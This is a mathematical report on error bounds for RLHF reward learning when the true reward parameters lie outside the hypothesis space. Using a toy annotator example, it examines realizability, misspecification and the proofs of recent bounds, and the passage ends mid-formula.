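# Error bounds for reward learning when the true reward parameters lie outside the hypothesis space

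## How reward parameters are learned, and three ways the true ones can be missing

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses people's choices to estimate a number for how good each possible outcome is. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can tell a better result from a worse one. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a program fits a reward function to the comparisons, and developers then train the model to produce answers with high reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with much of ChatGPT's early success.

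An error bound limits how far the estimated reward can be from the true one, for a given amount of data. Most such bounds assume that the true reward parameters are among those the program may return. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a bound under this assumption and leave open whether a meaningful one is possible without it.

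### From choices to a reward function

Suppose Ana reads pairs of answers to household questions, such as how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, and picks the more useful answer in each pair. She values the number of useful steps, k, which is always one, two or three. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each answer y to a prompt x. The learner, the program that estimates the reward function, searches only a family of functions r_θ, each determined by a vector of numbers θ, the reward parameters. The simplest family for Ana has a single parameter, with r_θ = θk. The hypothesis space Θ is the set of vectors the learner may return, and θ* is the true vector, if one exists.

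Larger problems have the same structure. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards of the form θᵀφ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numerical features. For a language model, φ is usually the network without its last layer. If developers train the whole network instead, θ contains all of its weights.

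Ana does not always pick the answer with the higher reward. The usual assumption about her slips is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, Ana prefers each with probability 0.5. If θ* = 1, she prefers a two-step answer to a one-step answer with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and a three-step answer to a one-step answer with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. An assumption like this about how a person's reward leads to their choices is called a behaviour model.

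The learner uses the formula to estimate θ from Ana's choices. For each candidate θ, it computes the probability of the choices she actually made, and it returns the candidate that makes them most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂. In practice, the program minimizes the average of −log σ(r_θ(chosen) − r_θ(rejected)) over the n comparisons, which gives the same estimate. If Ana sees 100 pairs of a two-step and a one-step answer and chooses the two-step answer 73 times, the estimate is θ̂ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99. If she had happened to choose it 78 times, the estimate would be 1.27.

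Only differences in reward enter the formula, so Ana's choices cannot determine the overall level of reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same choice probabilities as 101, 102 and 103. The added constant can even vary by prompt, since adding any b(x) to the reward leaves every pairwise preference unchanged, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out. Zhu and colleagues deal with this freedom by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero, while *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states its approximation results up to an additive constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ana's choices do determine the size of the differences, because doubling every reward changes her choice probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

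### From a reward function to a policy

Two-stage RLHF first fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and then optimizes a policy against it. A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer; here, the policy is the language model. Chen and colleagues write the second stage as finding the policy with the highest expected learned reward, but developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the expected reward to keep the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, often the model before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

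Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Lambert solves this for the reward, r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When this reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z(x) term cancels because both answers share a prompt. This leaves a likelihood that the learner can maximize directly over policies, so the policy serves as an implicit reward function. If β = 1 and the reference policy makes two answers equally likely, a policy that gives them probabilities of 73% and 27% implies a reward difference of about 1.

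### What a PAC guarantee promises

Ana's 78 picks instead of 73 show why an error bound on a finite sample cannot be certain. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, therefore uses two tolerances: an accuracy ε, the error one is prepared to accept, and a confidence 1 − δ, the probability of staying within it. In the definition of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a class of predictors H is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every source of examples that some predictor in H labels perfectly, n ≥ m(ε, δ) independent examples are enough to ensure that

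P(L(ĥ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ĥ is the predictor the algorithm returns, and L(ĥ) is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. For a finite class, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, so with 1,000 candidate predictors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 100 examples are enough.

Theorems on reward learning often bound a distance such as ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ instead of L(ĥ), and the bound typically shrinks like 1/√n. For Ana's single parameter, with pairs one step apart, the standard error is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000.

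In the textbook definition, realizability means that some predictor in H labels everything perfectly. Ana's choices are noisy, so no predictor gets them all right, and in reward learning realizability instead means θ* ∈ Θ. The assumption remains common. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also starts from a ground-truth θ* and a linear true reward. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that without realizability, no learner can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Their "agnostic" definition requires only an error within ε of that of the best predictor in the class. In reward learning, the counterpart of that best predictor is the vector θ° in Θ with the lowest expected loss, called the best in-class parameters.

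Estimation error is the distance between θ̂ and its target, θ* or θ°, that comes from having finitely many comparisons. Approximation error is the distance between the true reward and the nearest reward in the hypothesis space, and more data does not reduce it. A larger Θ can reduce approximation error but usually increases estimation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define both errors in terms of L. This fits reward learning poorly because a learner that had θ* exactly right would still mispredict 27% of Ana's choices between one-step and two-step answers, so L would be above zero even though the learned reward had no error.

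### Three cases

In each of the following examples, Ana compares all three pairs (one step against two, two against three, and one against three) equally often and infinitely many times, so any remaining error is not due to finite data. The family is still r_θ = θk.

In case 1 the true parameters exist but lie beyond the size limit on Θ. Suppose θ* = 2, so Ana chooses two steps over one 88% of the time, but the learner can return only values between −1 and 1. The likelihood keeps rising until θ = 2, so the learner returns θ̂ = 1 and predicts 73%, however much data it gets. Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both impose such a limit, Θ = {θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ B}. An analyst can choose a larger B, but this weakens the error bounds, because they depend on the slope of σ at the most extreme reward difference that Θ allows, and that slope falls towards zero as the differences grow. With several parameters,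 the limit can change the direction of θ̂ as well as its length, which may change the order of the answers.

In case 2, no parameter vector yields the true reward. Suppose Ana likes two steps but finds three fussy, so the true rewards for one, two and three steps are 0, 1 and 0. The difference between one and two steps requires θ = 1, and the difference between two and three requires θ = −1. No θ* exists, so the distance from θ̂ to θ* is undefined rather than large. The learner returns θ̂ = 0 and gives every answer the same score.

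However, whether θ* exists depends on the family. If the learner has k² as a second feature, 4k − k² reproduces Ana's rewards up to a constant, so θ* = (4, −1). This vector has length √17 ≈ 4.12, so a size limit of 4 would exclude it, and the example would move from case 2 to case 1.

Chen and colleagues rule out the two cases by separately assuming that some θ* parameterizes the true reward and that this θ* lies in Θ. They defend the first assumption on the ground that everyone learns rewards with parameterized neural networks, which takes it for granted. This describes practice fairly but is hardly evidence that the assumption holds. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* is more careful, stating that fitting a linear layer on top of a network does not establish realizability and that, under misspecification, the approximation error need not vanish with more preference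 data.

In case 3 the true reward is available but the behaviour model is wrong. Let θ* = 1, well inside Θ, but suppose that one time in five Ana is not really reading and picks at random. She now takes two steps over one 68% of the time, which fits θ ≈ 0.78, and three over one 80% of the time, which fits θ ≈ 0.71. The learner settles on 0.74. Carelessness is a mild departure from the Bradley-Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists others: people regard some answers as equally good, their preferences need not be transitive, and the alternatives on offer can affect how they judge an answer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) stresses cycles, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle belongs to case 3 if Ana has a stable reward and misjudges it. If she values the cycle itself, no reward function represents her preferences, so θ* does not exist either.

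This report's question concerns cases 1 and 2. In case 3, θ* is well defined and lies in Θ, so realizability holds. In all three cases, however, no member of Θ generates Ana's choices, so the likelihood is what statisticians call misspecified. With enough data, the maximum likelihood estimate then approaches θ°, which need not be the truth.

### What a guarantee could bound

A theorem could bound the distance in parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖. Zhu and colleagues do this with a norm that depends on the data, so errors along a direction of θ in which the compared answers never differ add nothing to the distance. For example, if the two answers in every pair Ana compares are equally polite, the distance does not include an error in the weight on politeness. Parameter distance has another drawback for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the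 reward.

The second candidate is the distance between reward functions. Since the additive constant is arbitrary, it has to compare differences in reward, for instance by the largest error in r(y₁) − r(y₂) over all pairs of answers. A weaker alternative is the average error over the pairs in the data. Both measures make sense in case 2.

The third is the suboptimality gap, J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is expected true reward, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy obtained from the learned reward. It requires a true reward but no θ*. For Ana's examples, let π̂ always give the answer with the highest learned reward and break ties at random:

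| Example | θ̂ | Distance to θ* | Largest error in a reward difference | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: θ* = 2, size limit 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Case 2: true rewards 0, 1, 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 0.67 |
| Case 3: θ* = 1, careless choices | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0 |

In cases 1 and 3 the estimate never becomes correct, but Ana loses nothing because the three-step answer still ranks first. She loses something only in case 2, even though its reward error is smaller than case 1's.

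A small error in the parameters implies a small error in the rewards if r_θ changes slowly with θ. A small error in the rewards in turn implies a small gap. The learned reward scores the answer π̂ gives at least as high as the truly best answer. If the best answer's true reward is higher, the learned difference between the two is therefore wrong by at least that amount, so the gap cannot exceed the largest error in a reward difference. Chen and colleagues go from parameter error to the gap in a single theorem, with a constant that depends on the data. Neither implication holds in reverse, and in case 2 there is no parameter error to start from.

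## The guarantees that assume the true parameters are available, and where the proofs use this

When θ* lies in Θ, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches it as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues bounded the rate for linear rewards. Their bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that does not shrink to zero with more data, which Chen and colleagues later removed. Both proofs measure every error from θ*, so checking each step shows which ones fail when θ* lies outside Θ.

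### Linear rewards

For a reward θᵀφ(x, y), let uᵢ be the features of one answer in comparison i minus the features of the other, so that θᵀuᵢ is their difference in reward. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of parameters, B the size limit on Θ, and C a constant that depends on none of these.

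The matrix Σ is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the data, and ‖v‖_Σ means √(vᵀΣv). When λ = 0, the square of the left-hand side is the squared error in the reward difference, (θ̂ᵀuᵢ − θ*ᵀuᵢ)², averaged over the pairs that people compared. The theorem therefore bounds a distance between reward functions as well as between parameters, but the distance between reward functions covers only those pairs.

A positive λ gives some weight to directions of θ that the data do not cover, but adds the term λB². If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, λ can shrink like 1/n. In both cases the bound is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

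The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that Θ allows. If no feature vector is longer than L, these differences lie between −2LB and 2LB, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) In Ana's one-parameter problem, the largest difference in steps is two, so γ is 0.105 for B = 1, 0.018 for B = 2 and 0.000045 for B = 5. The bound is proportional to 1/γ, so it weakens quickly as B grows.

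### The term that stays when rewards are nonlinear

In a neural network, the reward is not linear in θ. Let η be the difference in reward between the two answers in a comparison. The gradient ∇η, taken with respect to θ, now does the work of uᵢ, and Σ is the average of ∇η∇ηᵀ at θ*. Suppose that the gradient of r_θ is never longer than b₁ and that its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, never exceeds b₂ in norm. Theorem A.2 of Zhu and colleagues then gives

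‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B²).

As n grows, the first term vanishes, and the analyst can let λ shrink as well, but the term (b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B² remains. For linear rewards, b₂ = 0, so this term is zero and the theorem reduces to the linear one.

The bound is less informative when the reward is more curved. Since θ̂ and θ* both lie within B of the origin, the left-hand side cannot exceed 4b₁B for λ = 0, regardless of the data. The theorem improves on this limit only if b₂ is small compared with γb₁², roughly, which means the reward is close to linear.

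The leftover term comes from the proof method rather than from the learning problem. Zhu and colleagues show that θ* minimizes the expected loss even for nonlinear rewards. The expected loss at θ is the entropy of Ana's choices, which does not depend on θ, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero at θ*. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain a bound that vanishes.

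### A bound that vanishes, and its conditions

Chen and colleagues obtain such a guarantee. (The paper's page headers have 03/2025, but the journal's citation record gives 2026.) They require the labels to be right on average. If p is the label of a comparison, 1 when the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, its expected value must be σ(η) at θ*. Labels can also fall between 0 and 1, so Ana could mark a slight preference for the first answer as 0.6.

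Their Theorem 1 uses two more constants: c₁ bounds each second derivative of the reward, and c₂ bounds the gradient of each second derivative. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For λ = 0, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ, once n is large enough,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂))/(2a₂),

where

- a₀ = √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n),
- a₁ = γ − (dc₁/α)·√(8 log(2d²/δ)/n),
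- a₂ = K/α^(3/2), with K = 8γb₁b₂ + d(b₁c₁ + 2c₂).

If α does not shrink as n grows, only a₀ and part of a₁ depend on n. For large n, the right-hand side is close to a₀/γ, which falls like 1/√n. For linear rewards, a₂ is zero and the bound is a₀/a₁.

Chen and colleagues' advance is for nonlinear rewards. They also present the linear bound as an improvement, because the earlier one keeps the term λB² for a fixed λ. This comparison is not quite fair, because their theorem requires α > 0, which makes Σ invertible, and the earlier bound then also holds with λ = 0 and vanishes at the same rate.

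The condition α > 0 requires that Σ have no zero eigenvalue. A zero eigenvalue means that θ can move in some direction without changing, to first order, any reward difference in the data, so the learner cannot estimate θ along that direction. Because Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices, α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual when developers train a whole language model as the reward model. Some networks fail the condition with any amount of data. If a hidden unit outputs max(0, input), doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves every reward the same, so there is a flat direction at almost every θ. A constant added by the last layer also creates a flat direction, because it cancels from every difference. The small network that Chen and colleagues train on a simulated running robot has no such constant, which leaves it with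 84 parameters.

**The limit on B.** The proof of Theorem 1 ends in a quadratic inequality, −a₂e² + a₁e − a₀ ≤ 0, for the error e = ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ. The inequality holds if e is small, but also if e is large. Chen and colleagues exclude the large values by requiring, for λ = 0,

B < (a₁ + √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂))/(8a₂b₁),

which makes Θ too small to contain two points so far apart.

The large values can occur because swapping two hidden units of a network leaves every reward unchanged. If Θ contained both versions of θ*, the learner could not determine which one to return, however much data it had.

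The theorem requires a very small Θ. Working through the constants shows that the limit on B is below γα/(2K) for any choice of λ. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4b₁², so α is at most 4b₁²/d. For 84 parameters, if b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ all equal 1, B must be below about 0.000024. No reward function in Θ then differs from the one at θ = 0 by more than 0.000024 on any answer. Smaller second and third derivatives relax the limit, and for linear rewards it disappears. For an ordinary network, though, the theorem seems to apply only within a tiny neighbourhood that must already contain θ*. Requiring a smaller B makes realizability less plausible, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss.

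They stress that their bound needs no restriction on the complexity of the reward class. This is true if complexity means the number of functions in the class, which earlier bounds for nonlinear rewards depend on. But d, the four derivative bounds and the limit on B restrict the class in other ways.

**From the true parameters to the learned ones.** Nobody can compute Σ at θ*, because nobody knows θ*. Theorem 2 therefore replaces it with the same matrix at θ̂, whose smallest eigenvalue α̂ the analyst can calculate. In place of a₀ the theorem has

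â₀ = b₁·√(8d log(2d/δ)/n)/√(λ + α̂),

and a₁ and a₂ keep their form with α̂ in place of α.

The extra factor log(2d/δ) arises because θ̂ depends on the labels. The inequality behind Theorem 1 treats the matrix as fixed while the labels vary, so it no longer applies. Chen and colleagues instead bound each entry of the gradient separately and combine the d bounds. The result also gives a rule for collecting data, which is to ask people to compare pairs that raise α̂. An analyst still needs to know γ and the derivative bounds to calculate a numerical bound on the error.

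**From parameter error to lost reward.** Theorem 3 states that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (2b₁/√(λ + α))·‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI}.

The Euclidean norm of θ̂ − θ* is at most its data-weighted norm divided by √(λ + α). The error in the learned reward of any answer is at most b₁ times this Euclidean norm, so the error in the difference between two rewards is at most 2b₁ times it. The gap is at most the largest error in such a difference. The same argument gives Theorem 4, with α̂ in place of α and the matrix evaluated at θ̂.

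The division by √(λ + α) matters. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four possible answers in which the data-weighted error goes to zero, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward still loses at least 0.1 in expectation for every n > 1. They fix this with pessimism, choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance over the reward functions compatible with the data.

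Pessimism can also rule out the best answer. In an example by Chen and colleagues, people compare the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but never see the fourth, which is the best. The data are compatible with a very low reward for the fourth answer, so a pessimistic learner never gives it. θ* may well lie in Θ in this example, so realizability alone does not make a guarantee useful.

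### Where the proofs use the true parameters

Let ℓ(θ) be the average of the negative log-likelihood over the data, and write Δ = θ̂ − θ*. By Taylor's theorem,

ℓ(θ̂) = ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ + ½Δᵀ∇²ℓ(θ′)Δ

for some θ′ on the line between θ* and θ̂. If ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), it follows that

½Δᵀ∇²ℓ(θ′)Δ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ.

The left-hand side grows with the square of the error if the loss curves upwards. The right-hand side grows only in proportion to the error, and its factor ∇ℓ(θ*) is small when n is large. A large error would therefore violate the inequality. For linear rewards, the left-hand side is at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ², and the right-hand side is at most ‖Δ‖_Σ times a quantity of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives the linear bound.

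Both papers leave out the factor ½. The unspecified constant C of Zhu and colleagues absorbs it, but Chen and colleagues give explicit constants, so restoring the ½ doubles a₀ and â₀. Suppose Ana makes 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over her three pairs and θ* = 1. With the corrected constants, Theorem 1 places θ̂ within 0.47 of θ* for B = 1 and within 2.8 for B = 2, at 95% confidence. The standard error is about 0.02, so the bound is very loose even when all its assumptions hold.

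**The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true parameters.** The inequality ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*) holds because θ̂ has the lowest loss in Θ and θ* is in Θ. If θ* is outside Θ, it may fit the data better than any parameter the learner can return. Chen and colleagues justify this step by realizability, adding that θ* minimizes the loss. On a finite sample θ* usually doesn't minimize the loss, and the step doesn't require it to. Zhu and colleagues correctly use the fact that θ̂ minimizes the loss over Θ.

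**The label noise averages to zero at the true parameters.** The gradient of the loss at θ* is the average of (σ(η) − p)∇η. If θ* generated the labels, the expected value of p is σ(η) for each pair, so the gradient shrinks like 1/√n. Both proofs hold the compared pairs fixed and treat only the labels as random, which works because the expected error is zero for every pair. Theorem 2's formula contains only learned parameters, but its proof also uses this fact to bound the gradient at θ*.

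**Part of the curvature averages to zero.** For a single comparison, the Hessian of the loss is

σ′(η)∇η∇ηᵀ + (σ(η) − p)∇²η.

The first part never curves downwards, and its average makes the loss curve upwards. The second part depends on the label and can have either sign.

Zhu and colleagues replace the second part with its worst possible value for every comparison, which produces their leftover term. Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that σ(η) − p averages to zero at θ*, so positive and negative contributions cancel. They tested this in a simulation with two parameters and four possible outcomes, where the size of the second part, averaged over 100 runs, fell roughly like 1/√n.

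The proof needs the curvature at θ′, though, and θ′ depends on the labels through θ̂. Chen and colleagues therefore split each entry of the second part into its value at θ* and its change from θ* to θ′. The value at θ* is at most of order c₁/√n. The change is at most (b₁c₁ + 2c₂)‖θ′ − θ*‖, so it is small if the estimate is close to θ*. It contributes to a₂, and so to the limit on B.

Both proofs also use realizability in two less visible ways. They apply the bounds on the slope of σ and on the derivatives of the reward along the whole line segment from θ* to θ̂, but these bounds hold only inside Θ, so θ* must lie in Θ. They also use the fact that θ* and θ̂ are at most 2B apart, which follows from both points lying in Θ. Zhu and colleagues use this distance bound to obtain the term λB², and Chen and colleagues use it to exclude the large solutions of the quadratic inequality.

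### Which steps fail

In case 1, θ* exists and generated the labels, so the errors at θ* still average to zero in both the gradient and the Hessian. But the comparison of fits fails. In the example with θ* = 2 and size limit 1, the expected loss is 0.274 at θ* and 0.343 at θ̂ = 1, so the inequality at the start of the proof is reversed. The slope bound also fails, because the slope of σ is at least 0.105 inside Θ but falls to 0.018 as θ approaches θ*.

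The computed bound does not reveal this. If we measure the steps from two, so that b₁ = 1, and restore the ½, the formula of Theorem 2 with B = 1 and Ana's 10,000 comparisons places θ̂ within 0.52 of θ*. The true distance is 1. With a million comparisons, the bound falls to 0.052, but the distance is still 1. For linear rewards the formula does not contain the labels, so it also gives 0.52 in case 2, where there is no θ*.

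In case 2, the proof fails at the first step because every step refers to θ*. The natural fix in both cases is to measure the error from the best in-class parameters θ° instead. This restores the comparison of fits, since θ° is in Θ by definition, but the other two steps need more care.

In the case 2 example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the family is θk and θ° = 0, so the learner predicts 50% for every pair. It underestimates how often Ana picks two steps over one by 23 percentage points and overestimates how often she picks three over two by the same amount. These errors cancel only when the learner weights them by ∇η, here the difference in steps, and averages over all pairs. That cancellation is the condition for a minimum, so it holds whenever θ° lies in the interior of Θ. But it depends on the mix of pairs, so the proof has to treat the pairs as random too.

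If θ° lies on the edge of Θ, the average gradient can be nonzero. In the case 1 example it is −0.17 at θ° = 1, so the loss would keep falling if θ could rise above 1. The proof still holds for linear rewards. Every permitted move away from 1 raises the expected loss, so the extra term has the sign the proof requires.

The Hessian is harder to handle because its second part weights the same errors by ∇²η instead of ∇η, and the condition for a minimum does not constrain that average. Suppose the case 2 learner uses a family in which the reward is θk, plus an extra sθ² for two-step answers. No θ in this family reproduces Ana's rewards either, and the gradient is still zero at θ = 0. At that point, the first part of the Hessian averages 0.5 and the second part averages −0.31s. For s = 1, the total curvature is 0.19, less than half of the first part alone, and more data does not remove the difference.

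For s = 2, the curvature is −0.12 and θ = 0 is no longer a minimum. The expected loss is lowest at both θ ≈ 0.32 and θ ≈ −0.32. Ana prefers two-step answers, but the first value ranks three-step answers highest and the second ranks one-step answers highest. A learner with any finite sample may end up near either value, so its distance from a given one need not shrink as the sample grows. If some θ* in this family had generated the labels, the second part would average to zero at θ* for any s.

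Linear rewards avoid this because ∇²η is zero. The Hessian is then σ′(η)∇η∇ηᵀ, which does not contain the labels, so the loss curves upwards by the same amount whoever made the choices. The argument can therefore use θ° in place of θ*, and bounds on ‖θ̂ − θ°‖ rely on this.

| Step in the proof | Case 1, error measured from θ* | Case 1, error measured from θ° | Case 2, error measured from θ° |
|---|---|---|---|
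| θ̂ fits the data at least as well as the reference point | fails | holds | holds |
| The gradient at the reference point averages to zero | holds | fails in general if θ° is on the edge of Θ; harmless for linear rewards | holds if θ° is in the interior of Θ |
| The label-dependent part of the Hessian averages to zero | holds | holds for linear rewards, not in general | holds for linear rewards, not in general |

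A bound around θ° would still leave out the distance from θ° to the true parameters, which is 1 in the case 1 example and undefined in case 2. When Chen and colleagues introduce realizability, they remark that problems outside the PAC framework can yield only approximately optimal solutions within the solution space (their name for Θ), but they do not say how good such a solution would be. In their conclusion, they write that when the optimal parameters are not in the solution space, "whether a meaningful error bound ...". Read literally, this is case 1, since it presupposes that optimal parameters exist somewhere.

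## Theorems about the best available parameters

Learning theorists and statisticians have proved several bounds on the distance from θ̂ to the best in-class parameters θ°, mostly without reward learning in mind. A short argument bounds the remaining distance, from θ° to the truth, in case 1 if rewards are linear. A similar argument works in case 2 if we measure the distance between rewards instead of parameters.

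### Competing with the best candidate

Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that some predictor in the class is right. Haussler (1992), in *Decision Theoretic Generalizations of the PAC Model*, extended PAC learning to a general framework that includes regression and parameter estimation. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, built on this work. In their definition, an algorithm draws m(ε, δ) observations from an unknown distribution and returns a predictor h that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

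L(h) ≤ opt(T) + ε.

L(h) is now the expected loss of h on a fresh observation, for any bounded loss function, and opt(T) is the lowest expected loss among the predictors in a "touchstone" class T. The algorithm may choose h from a class H larger than T, but for now we assume H = T.

When H is finite, the sample sizes with and without realizability take only a few lines to derive. With realizability, some predictor labels everything correctly, so the learner can return any predictor that makes no mistakes on the sample. A predictor whose true error exceeds ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such predictor survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn), and this equals δ at the sample size given earlier,

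n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

Without realizability, even the best predictor makes mistakes, and the learner has to compare average losses. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses Hoeffding's inequality here. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average over n examples differs from the expected loss by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding this up over the class and setting the total equal to δ gives

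n = (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

All the averages are then accurate to within ε/2. The predictor with the lowest average can look better than it is by up to ε/2, and the best predictor can look worse than it is by the same amount, so the predictor the learner picks is at most ε worse than the best one.

For 1,000 predictors and ε = δ = 0.05, the formulas give 199 examples with realizability and 8,478 without it. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

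Suppose Ana's learner chooses among 1,000 values of θ spread evenly between −2 and 2. Its log loss can exceed 1, so the second formula must be corrected. If reward differences lie between −D and D, the log loss varies over a range of width D, and the required sample size is multiplied by D². Here D = 4, because θ is at most 2 in size and answers differ by up to two steps, so the learner needs about 135,600 comparisons.

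Even then, the guarantee covers only the loss. If Ana compares her three pairs equally often, the second derivative of the expected loss is at least 0.094 for θ between −2 and 2. A loss within 0.05 of the lowest then ensures only that θ̂ is within √(2 × 0.05/0.094) ≈ 1.03 of θ°, which is about a quarter of the interval's length.

Kearns and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can agnostically learn even simple conjunctions ("A and not B"), because the learner must find the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. Linear rewards avoid this problem because the log loss is convex in θ. For neural networks, a theorem about θ° assumes that training finds parameters with close to the lowest loss.

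### What the maximum likelihood estimate approaches

Let q be the true probability that a person prefers the first answer in a comparison, η_θ the learned difference in reward, and L(θ) the expected log loss. As before, the only part of L(θ) that depends on θ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the prediction σ(η_θ), so θ° is the vector in Θ whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in this sense. Statisticians call these predictions the Kullback-Leibler projection of the truth onto the model.

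White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) showed that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, though this limit may not be the quantity the analyst wants. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation. By the law of large numbers, the average loss at each θ approaches L(θ). If L has a unique minimum at θ°, the minimizer of the average loss approaches θ° under suitable regularity conditions.

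To find the spread around θ°, assume that θ° lies in the interior of Θ. The gradient of the average loss is zero at θ̂, so a Taylor expansion around θ° gives

0 ≈ ∇ℓ(θ°) + H(θ̂ − θ°),

where H is the Hessian of L at θ°. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ°) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. If G is the covariance matrix of one such term, the central limit theorem gives

√n(θ̂ − θ°) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹).

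The matrix H⁻¹GH⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance. When the model is correct, G = H and it reduces to H⁻¹, the usual covariance of a maximum likelihood estimate.

For linear rewards, the difference between the two matrices has a simple form. If s = σ(θ°ᵀu) is the predicted probability for a pair with feature difference u, then

G − H = E[(q − s)(1 − 2s)uuᵀ].

When each pair lists the learner's favoured answer first, s ≥ 0.5. A pair then adds to G − H if the learner overestimates how often that answer wins (q < s). Standard errors are therefore too small for an overconfident learner and too large for an underconfident one.

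Suppose a second step is worth 3 to Ana and a third is worth nothing, so the true rewards for one, two and three steps are 0, 3 and 3. The family is still θk, and she compares all three pairs equally often, which gives θ° = 1.18. After 10,000 comparisons, the sandwich formula gives a standard error of 0.0197 and the usual formula gives 0.0211, a slight overstatement. The usual formula can also understate the error. If θ* = 5 and Ana picks at random one time in five, its standard error is 14% too small.

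These corrections matter less than which quantity the interval estimates. In the example with rewards 0, 3 and 3, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 1.22, but no step has a value in that range for Ana. The second step is worth 3 to her and the third is worth 0.

If θ° lies on the edge of Θ, the estimate isn't approximately normal. Let θ* = 3 and Θ = [−2, 2], and let Ana compare only answers that are one step apart. The learner returns exactly 2 when she picks the longer answer more than 88% of the time, and on average she picks it 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the estimate differs from 2 in fewer than one experiment in 200. An analyst who repeated the experiment would see almost no variation and could easily mistake the estimate for a very precise one.

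### Finite samples

White's theorem describes the limit of infinitely many comparisons with a fixed number of parameters. Spokoiny's *Parametric estimation. Finite sample theory* (2011) covers finite samples and also allows the model to be wrong, defining the target as the best parametric fit. It bounds the log-likelihood near θ° above and below by quadratic functions, whose maxima are easy to calculate. For independent observations, the sample size must be at least of the order of the number of parameters. One condition is that G is no larger than a constant times H, which limits the gradient noise relative to the curvature.

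Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, obtain a more explicit result for linear predictors, including logistic regression. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards is logistic regression on feature differences, so the result carries over directly. They define an effective dimension d_eff as the trace of H⁻¹G, which equals d if the model is correct. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

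‖θ̂ − θ°‖_H² ≤ C·K²·d_eff·log(e/δ)/n,

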